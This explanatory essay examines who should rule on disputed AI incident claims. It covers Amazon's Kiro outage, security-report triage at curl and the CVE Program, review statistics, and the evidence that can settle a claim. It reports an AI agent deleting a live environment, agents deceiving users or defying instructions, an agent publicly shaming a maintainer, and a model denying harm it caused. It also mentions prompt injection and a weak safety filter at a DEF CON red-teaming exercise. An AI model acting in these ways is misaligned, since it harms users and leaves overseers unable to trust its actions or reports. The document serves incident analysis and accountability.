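# Who should adjudicate disputed claims that an AI incident or failure occurred

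## What is in dispute when an AI incident is contested

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system allegedly contributed to harm or nearly did. Users, journalists, researchers and the companies' own staff report such events. A dispute begins when the company that built or ran the system responds that the event never happened, that the AI played no part in it, or that it was too minor to count as an incident.

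No single body settles these arguments. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at the US standards agency NIST, counted about 23 organisations in incident reporting, seven that track AI or algorithmic incidents and five around vulnerability databases, with dozens more in neighbouring fields such as child safety. McGregor runs the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported AI harms. But a dispute between Amazon and a newspaper in early 2026 shows how different receiving a report can be from deciding whether it is true.

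### An outage at Amazon

On 20 February 2026 the Financial Times reported, in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, had suffered at least two outages involving its own AI tools. The better documented one was in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells to customers, make changes to a live system. According to four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" as its fix, and a service that customers use to track their cloud spending went down for 13 hours. Employees told the paper that the AI tools had the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval in either outage, though they normally would. One senior employee called the outages "small but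 entirely foreseeable".

In the article, Amazon said it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer in December had wider permissions than expected. Later that day, Amazon repeated the point more forcefully in a public rebuttal. It blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that the event affected only one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had inquired about it. Amazon called the interruption brief without saying how long it lasted, and did not deny that Kiro had made the change.

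The second outage is less clear. Amazon's post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Yet the Financial Times had quoted the company as saying that the second incident did not touch a "customer facing AWS service", which seems to admit that there was one. An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire, a technology news site, that the event did take place, but in another part of Amazon. The denial was therefore about where the event happened, though anyone who read only the blog post would have thought that nothing had happened.

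A second round followed in March, over Amazon's retail website. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that locked shoppers out of checkout for six hours. An internal briefing note, quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent "trend of incidents". Roytburg wrote that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document prepared for the meeting, and that the later one lacked the reference to AI.

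Amazon replied in another post that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that in the one case "the cause was unrelated to AI". According to the same post, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. That flaw may well be the most useful thing to fix, but the AI tool's bad advice was unrelated only under a very narrow definition of cause.

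### Questions of fact

The December dispute over whether AI caused an outage involved at least six questions: whether the event happened, whether the AI contributed, whether anyone was harmed, whether the event met the definition of an incident, how severe it was, and who was responsible. The two sides agreed on more of these than their tone suggests.

Both sides agreed that the December event happened, and Amazon never denied that Kiro was at work when it did. They disputed whether Kiro contributed to it. The phrase "user error, not AI error" is misleading here because it treats the two as alternatives. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD, sets out the ways an AI system can be linked to an incident. The system can be the direct cause or a contributing factor, or it can fail to act when it should have. It can also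 be involved indirectly, including through human error, and the paper's examples of operator error include "incorrect system configuration". Several links can hold at once, so under this scheme a misconfigured role would be recorded as one of the links, and the event would still count as an AI incident.

Amazon's better argument was that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. That is true, but it matters more whether this outage probably would have happened without Kiro, that is, whether an engineer with the same excessive permissions and the same problem to solve would have deleted the environment. The AI Incident Database's editors apply roughly this test when they decide what to list. The question is factual, and the answer is probably in Amazon's logs of the engineer's instructions and the agent's steps, but outsiders can't check it.

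The third factual question is how much harm the incident caused. Customers in one region lost access to a cost dashboard for 13 hours. Amazon says no customers inquired about it, which is evidence against serious harm. But it is weak evidence of how many customers tried to load the page and gave up, which Amazon could count.

These questions are factual, but they can still be hard to answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than 750 incidents and treats uncertainty about cause and the extent of harm as something editors have to plan for. More evidence would still narrow disagreements about these questions, though it would help less with the other three.

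### Questions of definition

Two people can agree on every fact of an event and still disagree about whether it was an incident, because they apply different rules for what counts as one. McGregor recalled in his NIST talk that "incident" was chosen over "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions", which left out intentional harm, over "vulnerabilities" and "hazards", which do not name events, and over "crashes" and "recalls", which were too specific. In AI, "incident" includes accidents, but aviation, the most common model for AI reporting, separates the two. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* gives the example of a cockpit fire, which is an incident if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns them.

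Three neighbouring terms need separating from it. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident but has not yet done so; the AI Incident Database calls this an issue. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, illustrated the category with research in which small alterations to street signs fooled machine-learning systems. The weakness was real, but nobody had yet exploited it on a road, so it did not qualify as an incident. A flaw is behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on its safety, security or purpose, whether or not harm followed. A vulnerability, in computer security, is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. (Availability means that the system works when people need it.)

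A developer who denies that an incident occurred and a reporter who says one did can both be right, because published definitions differ. Suppose a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a drug, which its developer's policy forbids, and the user ignores the advice. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common AI reporting form, defines an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in "harm, loss, or policy violations", so the wrong dose counts because it broke a policy. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) usually treats a wrong answer that nobody relies on as an issue or a plain product error. Under the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, the same exchange is at most a hazard. A security team would probably not call it a vulnerability, since no attacker gains anything from it.

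The Kiro outage is also a borderline case. The harms that qualify under the OECD's definition are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The loss of a cost dashboard does not fit clearly under any of them. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry with AI-generated text in the OECD's monitor of news reports about AI incidents, nevertheless classifies the event as an incident because it treats cloud computing in general as critical infrastructure. One can defend that reading, since Perset and colleagues include information technology infrastructure in their list of critical functions, or object that being unable to see a bill for half a day disrupts nothing critical. Settling this disagreement would take a better rule, or someone with the authority to interpret the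 existing one, rather than more evidence about what Kiro did in December.

### Questions of judgement

Severity depends partly on measurement and partly on what one chooses to measure. Perset and colleagues offer a scale that runs from hazard and serious hazard through incident and serious incident to disaster, but somebody still has to decide where an event falls on it. Amazon called the December event "extremely limited" and said it affected one region of 39. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, objected that the outage took down the cost service for the whole of AWS's mainland China partition, a group of regions that AWS keeps separate from the rest. Both descriptions can fit the same outage, but they leave quite different impressions. The Financial Times itself noted that neither disruption was nearly as severe as the 15-hour AWS failure of October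 2025, which took ChatGPT offline.

People also disagree about how much weight to give to what might have happened. In one case, an agent deleted a live environment without a second person's approval, and the environment turned out to hold a cost dashboard. People who grade outcomes will call that trivial, but those who want to prevent the next outage will care more about the missing approval.

Responsibility is even harder to settle. Blame could fall on the engineer who let the agent run, whoever configured the role, Kiro's designers, who built a tool that could take the step, or managers, who according to employees wanted four in five developers to be coding with AI at least once a week. Quinn, a consultant who advises companies on their AWS bills and writes about Amazon, argues that the company sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect its product's. This is his opinion about Amazon's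 motive, and he offers no inside evidence for it. But he is right that "user error" blames people, and logs alone are not enough to decide how to divide blame between a person, a tool and an employer.

Probably the most common mistake in these disputes is to present an answer about who was responsible as an answer about whether the AI contributed. Amazon does this in its statements, but Kiro may still have contributed to what happened even if the engineer deserves all the blame. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat evidence that a system contributed as proof that it was at fault. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that an "implicated" system need not be solely responsible, and that listing it does not prove that it had a technical defect or that its developer broke the law.

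### What depends on the answer

The cause of an incident affects what needs to be fixed. After the December incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which was sensible whichever account is correct. But if the agent's readiness to delete a working environment was part of the cause, the tool may need changing too, and customers who run it with broad permissions have reason to want a warning. Legal duties can also depend on the cause. Some AI laws, including the EU's, require companies to report sufficiently serious incidents, and a company that decides AI was not the cause will also conclude that it has nothing to report under those laws.

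Companies also have financial reasons to dispute incident claims. McGregor said in his talk that companies need records of accidents and malfunctions to improve their products, but the same records can be used in product-liability claims. He called this combination "politically challenging". Amazon also had a reputation to protect, because it sells the kind of tool it was defending. Its cloud division, AWS, had $35.6 billion in revenue in the quarter before the dispute.

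The least visible stake is the accuracy of incident statistics, which policymakers use to see where risks are growing. Errors in them can remain after news coverage ends. The OECD's entry repeats the figure of "at least two outages" at AWS, which Amazon disputes. It also describes Kiro's changes as "unauthorized", although the Financial Times had reported that engineers allowed them.

Anyone who decides a contested claim can err by accepting a false one or rejecting a true one. Accepting a false claim harms a company or a named engineer who did nothing wrong, misdirects repair work and inflates the incident count. Amazon complained in March that other outlets kept repeating false assertions even after the Financial Times had corrected some of them. If its account is accurate, the repetition harmed the company. Rejecting a true claim leaves the fault unfixed and other users of the system unwarned.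 It also makes the incident count too low and discourages the person who reported the problem from reporting again.

These harms fall on different people. Amazon could answer an unfair story the day it appeared and reach millions of people, whereas customers exposed to a wrongly dismissed fault may never learn there was anything to contest. This is a reason to take claims against large companies seriously on modest evidence. It is a weaker reason when the accused is a small developer or an individual, and it doesn't justify fining anyone on the word of four anonymous sources. How much proof a claim needs depends on what will happen to the accused if someone accepts it.

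### Recording, coordinating, ruling and punishing

People who call for "someone" to adjudicate AI incidents may have any of four jobs in mind. Recording means entering a claim in a public archive with its source. Coordinating means getting the report to whoever can fix the problem and helping decide when to publish it. Ruling means deciding whether to accept the claim, and punishing means imposing a penalty such as a fine. The evidence required should rise from one job to the next, because a false claim does limited damage in an archive that labels it as a claim but a great deal when it leads to a penalty.

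One institution can do several of these jobs, but combining them affects what people will tell it, because a company has reason to say less to a body that can fine it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore includes whether an agency is regulatory among the design choices it examines.

In the Kiro case, the public bodies involved only recorded the claims. The AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page lists the December event as incident 1442, with "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the summary and Amazon's denial beside the accusation. According to the notes on the database's *Incidente 1442* (2026) page, editors created the record on 5 April 2026, more than three months after the outage. Atherton and McGregor's guide states that the database "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents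 and Hazards Monitor* likewise says the monitor does not independently verify the news reports it gathers. The only investigation that either side mentions is Amazon's internal postmortem.

Several kinds of body could do more to handle disputed claims about AI incidents, or already handle similar claims in other fields. Volunteer editors, such as those of the AI Incident Database, read public reports and decide which to list. Computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) receive reports, advise those affected and organise the response. Coordinators such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University pass reports from the people who find problems to the companies that must fix them. CVE Numbering Authorities, often the suppliers themselves, decide whether a claimed vulnerability gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, the standard public catalogue.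 Expert panels can judge whether a model's behaviour departs from what its developer published about it. Regulators can demand evidence and, where the law allows, impose penalties.

Reporting channels differ in what they accept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them and found that Google's AI programme accepts only vulnerabilities in Google's own systems, while the CERT Coordination Center accepts vulnerabilities in anyone's. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor accept hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents of every kind. Kiro's deletion of a live environment involved no attacker, so it fits these two databases far better than a channel for vulnerabilities, but neither database rules on whether a claim is true.

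## How reports are received and sorted before a ruling

Before anyone can rule on a disputed claim, someone has to take in the report, check that it is complete, look for earlier reports of the same problem, classify the problem, send the report to people who can act on it and prioritize it. Security teams call this work triage. Triage doesn't settle whether a claim is true, but sending a report to the wrong address or mistakenly closing it as a duplicate defeats the claim as surely as examining it and finding it false.

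curl, an open-source program and library for moving data over the internet, is a well-documented example of these steps. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about its security reports in unusual detail. He describes a team of seven experienced maintainers, one of whom usually responds to a new report within an hour. They quickly dismiss most reports because they do not identify a security problem, and they move ordinary bugs to the project's public tracker. Assessing a report takes from a few hours to several days.

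At curl, the people who sort the reports also rule on them, and they know the software well. A report about an AI system often has to pass through more organizations, because the model may come from one company and the product from another, and several outside bodies might accept or decline the report.

### What the forms collect

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and, between June and August 2025, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about how to design a better form. The shortest form, OpenAI's, has 7 fields and is hosted on Bugcrowd, a platform for bug bounties, which pay people for reporting faults. The longest has 53 fields and belongs to MITRE ATLAS, a project that tracks attacks on AI systems. People who file reports told the researchers they wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Both preferences are reasonable, because long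 forms discourage reporting and short ones leave out details the recipient needs.

Even the longer forms often omit details a developer needs to fix a fault: the model and its version, whether the user reached it through a website, a programming interface or a third-party product, and sometimes the user's country. Most of the 12 systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. This matters when a claim is disputed, because a developer who doesn't know which version produced an answer may be unable to reproduce it, and can then honestly reply that the problem does not seem to exist.

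Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form, the CERT Coordination Center's and the AI Incident Database's. The employees who told the Financial Times about Kiro would probably not have put their names on a form. But an anonymous reporter who leaves no address can't answer follow-up questions, and many reports with little detail become usable only after a few answers.

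Eight of the 12 have some process for sharing reports with other organisations. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same weakness probably affects the competitors' models. A researcher who finds a prompt that defeats five companies' chatbots may therefore have to report it to each company separately.

### Sorting by a few early questions

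FLARE-AI, a reporting form built by Longpre and colleagues, starts with three yes-or-no questions: has the flaw already caused harm, could someone with bad intent use it, and does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the normal submission and shows directions to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such material, even as evidence, can be a crime.

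The other two answers sort the report into one of four types: real-world incident, security incident, vulnerability or hazard. They also determine which questions appear next. For example, questions about an attacker's aims and resources appear only if malicious use is plausible. Six fields are required, and the reporter can fill in up to 30. Once the reporter selects the AI system, the form displays links to its developer's policies so the reporter can cite the rule the system may have broken.

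At the end, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the reporter's answers. The reporter can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once, or download it and send it manually. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, and it doesn't format them for regulators, so a company can't use it to meet a legal duty to report.

Someone reporting the Kiro outage would probably answer yes to the question about harm and no to the one about malice. The report would then count as a real-world incident and could go to Amazon and the incident databases together. An Amazon spokesperson filling in the same form might well answer no to the question about harm, and the software would classify that report as a hazard. FLARE-AI has no step for checking who is right. The classification only restates the reporter's claim, so a recipient who treats it as a finding is accepting a claim that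 no one has ruled on.

There is little evidence yet of how well the design works. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found, and their complaints led to clearer wording and an "unknown" option for people who could not identify the model. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work whether the form brings in more reports or speeds up their handling.

### When a report reaches the wrong person, or the right one ignores it

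Automatic routing helps only if the recipient trusts the message. In 2025 VulDB, one of the organisations that can assign CVE numbers, issued four for claimed vulnerabilities in Kamailio, an open-source server for internet telephony. According to Johansson (2025), in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq*, the project's security address had received an email about the claims, but a core developer took it for spam. The email was vague, did not name Kamailio and came from a server outside VulDB's domain. The developers learned of the entries from a public mailing list.

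Johansson works on Kamailio and had an interest in the outcome, but had sensible reasons for distrusting the email and warned colleagues that its links might lead to malware. Because the email was unconvincing, the Kamailio claims got public entries before anyone who knew the software had knowingly looked at them. VulDB later withdrew three numbers it had issued for dnsmasq, another networking program discussed in the same thread.

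Sometimes nobody is clearly responsible for handling a report. At a July forum on AI and vulnerability discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), Daniel Larson of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that AI tools were finding weaknesses in abandoned projects and in components buried inside other products, where it is unclear who should assign a number. Large companies have a milder version of this problem. Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA told the forum that it can be hard to work out which of a company's engineering teams should get a finding.

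### The flood of 2025 and 2026

Sorting reports takes time, and reports have increased much faster than the people available to sort them. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (May 2026) that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

At first the problem was poor reports. The curl team had confirmed more than 15 per cent of reports as real vulnerabilities in earlier years, but fewer than 5 per cent in 2025. Stenberg blamed much of the drop on "AI slop", reports that people had generated with a chatbot and sent in unchecked, though he thought human reports had got worse too. The CVE Board (2025), which oversees the CVE list, discussed the same trend that October. Its minutes give no figures but list several sources of weak reports besides AI, including automated website scans, students completing assignments and claims about software too old to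 test easily.

The reports then improved and kept coming. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dated the change at curl to March 2026. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use, and most were very good. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and git, told him they saw the same trend. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's confirmation rate had returned to 15 or 16 per cent. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer quoted by Willison (2026), said the Linux kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

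Public bodies are under the same strain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported that CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August. More than 700 people registered for the CVE Program's forum, where some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Many said the hardest part was now working out which findings were real, which were duplicates and which mattered. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. These answers come from people who chose to attend a meeting about the problem, and the organisers called their poll a beta test.

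Participants also said that obviously bad reports were disappearing and that wrong ones now often looked professional. This removes a shortcut for busy readers, who could once treat poor writing as a fair sign of a bad claim.

A batch of reports that curl received in November 2026 shows what reviewers now have to decide. It came from an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects for security problems, in which curl had enrolled. The first email listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the curl team confirmed five of them, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs, and found no problem in three. The patch suggested for the remaining one would have introduced the weakness that the report warned about.

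Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem in curl, but only five identified a vulnerability as curl defines it. The gap exists partly because the curl team had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. The disagreement in the other 36 cases was about definition, like the one over whether the Kiro outage was an AI incident.

None of these figures are for AI incidents, and the two kinds of report are only partly comparable. Anyone with a capable model can search public source code and produce hundreds of reports, while a genuine incident report depends on something having happened. But anyone can also prompt a model to invent an incident, and a false story about what a chatbot told somebody last month is harder to disprove than a false claim about a line of code.

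### Filters that maintainers have tried

Stenberg has tried more filters than most, and LWN covered the early ones. He asked people submitting reports to say whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He also tried public shaming, which helped somewhat but not enough.

Reputation scores reward reporters for a record of good reports. HackerOne, the platform that hosted curl's bounty, used them, but Stenberg found that they were not enough to keep the junk out. He still suspects that curl will eventually need to consider how reporters have behaved towards other projects. Reputation is a poor guide for AI incidents. A security researcher may file dozens of reports a year, but someone harmed by a chatbot will probably file one in a lifetime and has no record. A filter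 that favours known reporters would leave these people's reports until last.

The most drastic of the early measures was curl's decision to end its bug bounty on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded those payments, also shut down or restricted its programme, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. Reports to curl fell sharply at first, but the project had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused the drop. After curl returned to HackerOne in March, still without a bounty, reports rose above their earlier level. Stenberg also notes that Ruby, Node and Rails were still paying bounties and had seen no comparable rise. Money probably attracted some of the junk reports, but it can't have been the only cause.

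He rejected charging a fee for each report. Collecting small payments from many countries is a burden, refunds and complaints make more work, and some people with real findings would not pay. The last objection is much stronger for AI incidents, where people would have to pay to report that they had been harmed.

Other filters apply to the report rather than the reporter. Under the Linux kernel's current documentation, people who find bugs with AI should send them openly to the relevant maintainers, in a short message with a verified way to reproduce the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, presented a tool called MINT at the CVE Program's forum. The tool, which is still in development, checks whether the files and functions mentioned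 in a report exist, compares the claimed severity with the project's policy, and writes a summary for a human to review.

These checks suit software well and would work for some AI flaws, such as a prompt that reliably defeats a safety rule. But a reporter cannot reproduce an outage, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. An intake desk for AI incidents could still apply MINT's basic idea by checking that the named product exists, that it was on sale on the date given, and that the attached conversation log is intact.

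Since 26 October 2026 curl has also asked reporters to file everything below high severity in public. Each report starts with a tag marking it as awaiting assessment, and anyone may comment before the maintainers change the tag to none, low or medium. The maintainers will reassess if someone objects with a convincing argument. Stenberg hopes this will spread the work and keep the team honest. Public filing makes users somewhat less safe, since attackers can read about a weakness before the fix ships. Filing AI incident reports in public would also harm privacy, because they may contain medical details or private conversations.

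The crudest way to filter reports is to stop accepting them for a while. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced an early October release to fix 22 weaknesses, one of them severe. Only two months before, curl had ended a month-long break from accepting vulnerability reports. The maintainers rested, caught up on other work and would happily do it again. No emergency came up during the break, but Stenberg admitted when it ended that he could not yet know whether attackers had gained from the delay. That choice is reasonable for a small volunteer project, but it would not be for a body that people rely on to hear claims of serious harm.

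### What a second reviewer adds

Good filtering matters because even a skilled reviewer accepts many false reports when most reports are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are true, and a reviewer judges both true and false reports correctly 90 per cent of the time. The reviewer accepts 90 of the 100 true reports and 90 of the 900 false ones, so half of the accepted reports are false.

The share of true reports he receives matters more here than his skill. If 150 of the 1,000 reports were true, roughly the share at curl in its better years, about 61 per cent of the reports he accepted would be true. If he were just as careful but only 50 were true, closer to curl's experience in 2025, the figure would be 32 per cent.

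One remedy is staged review, which the organisers of an AI-testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference used in 2024. If a second reviewer, equally good and fully independent, re-examines the 180 accepted reports, and a claim succeeds only if both reviewers accept it, 81 of the 90 true reports and 9 of the 90 false ones remain. This makes 90 per cent of acceptances correct, but it raises the total number of true reports rejected from 10 to 19.

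| Who reviews | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | Share of acceptances that are right | True reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers | 81 | 9 | 90% | 19 |
| Two reviewers who partly share blind spots | 84 | 36 | 70% | 16 |
| Two reviewers with identical blind spots | 90 | 90 | 50% | 10 |
| Two independent reviewers, and a third where they disagree | 89 | 17 | 84% | 11 |

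Most of this gain depends on the two reviewers being independent. If both make the same mistakes, the second accepts the same 90 false reports and her review doesn't help. The middle case in the table assumes that she repeats the first reviewer's judgment on a third of the reports he accepted and judges the rest afresh. That modest overlap leaves four times as many false acceptances as two independent reviewers would.

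Reviewers are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Two engineers from the same company may share its view of what counts as a fault, and a well-written false report may fool them both. A reviewer who can see a colleague's verdict will tend to agree with it. AI reviewers could add to these shared mistakes if every desk uses the same model. At the CVE Program's forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned that models can misclassify reports or fail without a clear sign, and that people can manipulate them.

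The Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* notes that bugs found with AI tend to reach the security team from several researchers at once, "often on the same day". Two matching reports used to be decent confirmation of each other. If both people ran the same tool, the second report adds little evidence, so a triage desk that prioritizes a claim because five people sent it may be treating one tool's output as five independent findings.

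A third reviewer can recover some of the true reports that a strict second review rejects. In the example, the first two reviewers disagree about 90 reports, 9 of them true. An equally good and independent third reviewer who decides only those cases would accept about 8 of the 9 true reports and about 8 false ones. Adding this reviewer is a bad idea if an accepted claim leads to a fine, but a good one if it leads only to a warning that users can check for themselves.

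## What evidence can settle a disputed claim

Adding reviewers helps only if somebody can show them the evidence. In a typical dispute about an AI system, the user has a screenshot, the company running the product has the logs, and the developer knows which version of the model was in use. Reviewers can't answer every question from any one of these. For example, they could use Amazon's logs to prove that Kiro deleted the environment, but not to determine whether an engineer working alone would have done the same.

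| Evidence | What it can prove | Who usually holds it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or copied text | Very little alone, since anyone can fake it | The user | The user deletes it |
| Shared link to a conversation | That the service produced this output | The user and the chatbot company | Either one removes the page |
| Activity logs | What the system received, wrote and did, in order | The company running the system, sometimes the developer | Automatic deletion, often after 30 days |
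| Model version and settings | Which system produced the output | The developer and whoever set up the product | An update that nobody recorded |
| Reproduction | That the system can behave this way | Anyone with access to the same system | The developer fixes or retires the model |
| Random sample of outputs | How often the system fails | Anyone able to run enough prompts | The developer fixes or retires the model |
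| Comparison without the suspected cause | Whether that cause made a difference | Anyone able to rebuild the situation | Nobody recorded what led up to the harm |

### Screenshots, transcripts and news reports

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts about AI systems that deceived users or defied instructions. They regard share links as highly reliable because the links lead to a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own site, where users cannot doctor it. But an agent working in a programmer's command line produces no such page, so a screenshot is often the only evidence.

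A genuine transcript can still mislead. The user may exaggerate what happened, an ordinary mistake may look like deception, or the exchange may come from an experiment. To filter out such cases, Shaffer Shane and colleagues had an AI model score each post out of nine and counted those scoring five or more, the level at which innocent explanations seem less plausible than the worrying one. This reduced 183,420 candidate posts to 698 separate incidents, of which 516 scored exactly five. On 52 test posts, the model agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But the experts and the model all judged the same posts, so their agreement doesn't show that the screenshots were genuine.

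Their highest-scoring case shows what more evidence can add. An AI agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, after the project rejected the agent's code. An obvious explanation was that the agent's owner had told it to behave this way, but the instructions the owner later released contained no explicit order of that kind. This makes it less likely that the agent was following orders, though only the owner could supply this evidence, and it cleared the owner of having given them.

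News reports are one step further from the event. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, compared 253 records of incidents involving AI agents with the most detailed source available for each. They corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or a model name, and could not confirm 7. Two records contradicted their sources. In one of these, according to a headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

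### Logs, versions and settings

Logs are usually the best evidence of what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep timestamped records of the user's prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, any web pages or files the model read, its written reasoning, and its actions. With these records, an investigator can tell a misunderstood request from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

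But companies delete logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. If someone takes six weeks to find out where to complain, the logs may already be gone, even if no one acted in bad faith.

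Complete records don't always reveal the cause either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to the model and its training records, but could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which looked beneficial, had combined badly. Investigators can't rely on the system's own account instead. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and in 77 of them its final message omitted or denied the harm.

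The version matters because developers change their models without users noticing. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that users usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a problem after the developer has fixed it. A fix that protects users may therefore also leave the reporter unable to prove the claim.

The people in charge of a system are sometimes wrong about its settings. At the DEF CON event in 2024, participants tested OLMo, an open language model, together with WildGuard, a second model meant to stop harmful requests. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the judges discovered, while processing reports, that the system was more permissive than they had expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to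 refuse, instead of blocking the answer. Many of the reports reflected this design choice, which participants could not see.

### Reproducing the problem

If someone else can make the system fail in the same way, the company can no longer argue that it never does. An unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the failure proves much less, because the failure may be rare. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1 per cent of the time, a company that asks the question 30 times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 300 tries for a 95 per cent chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once. A company that says it could not reproduce a failure should therefore state how many times it tried and on which version.

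A reproduction can also fail because the report left out details. Wang and colleagues could reproduce several attacks only after restoring a product feature that the public report had omitted. In some of these attacks, the product automatically loaded an image in the agent's reply, which sent private data to the attacker.

### Why a single bad answer may prove little

Every language model makes mistakes, and its developer may have said so. McGregor and colleagues mention two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing precedents that a chatbot had invented. The harm was real, so both count as incidents, but they do not prove that the chatbots were less reliable than their developers had claimed. The most common reason for rejecting a report at DEF CON was that it gave another example of a known type of failure without evidence of a systematic problem.

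Cattell and colleagues note that some outputs are unacceptable even once, and a low average error rate does not excuse them. For all other outputs, the question is whether failures are more frequent than the developer stated, and answering it requires a sample of outputs.

Suppose a developer states in its model card, the published description of a model's purpose, performance and limits, that the model gets 1 per cent of ordinary questions wrong. A tester chooses 300 such questions at random. If the developer is right, about 3 answers should be wrong, but the tester finds 9.

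If the stated error rate of 1 per cent is right and errors are independent, the chance of exactly *k* wrong answers is C(300, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(300−*k*), where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* questions out of 300. Adding up the chances for 0 to 8 wrong answers gives 99.6 per cent, so 9 or more would occur about 0.4 per cent of the time. The stated rate is therefore probably too low. The sample suggests a true rate of around 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent.

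Suppose a user submits nine wrong answers but doesn't say how many questions he asked. If he asked 900, nine is the number to expect at the model card's 1 per cent error rate, and a model with that rate would give nine or more wrong answers over half the time. If he asked 2,000, the expected number is 20, so the model did much better than the card claims. The nine answers look the same in either case, so without the number of questions they are no evidence against the 1 per cent figure.

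Recording every attempt, as the software at DEF CON did, prevents participants from showing judges only the failures. A user at home can't easily prove that he made no other attempts, but the chatbot company can check if he used only one account.

Honest testers can mislead people too. If each of the 495 participants at DEF CON had asked a model with a true error rate of 1 per cent 300 random questions, one or two of them would probably have found nine or more errors by chance. If only those testers filed reports, the developer would look dishonest. Testing the model on a fresh random sample of questions would usually correct that impression.

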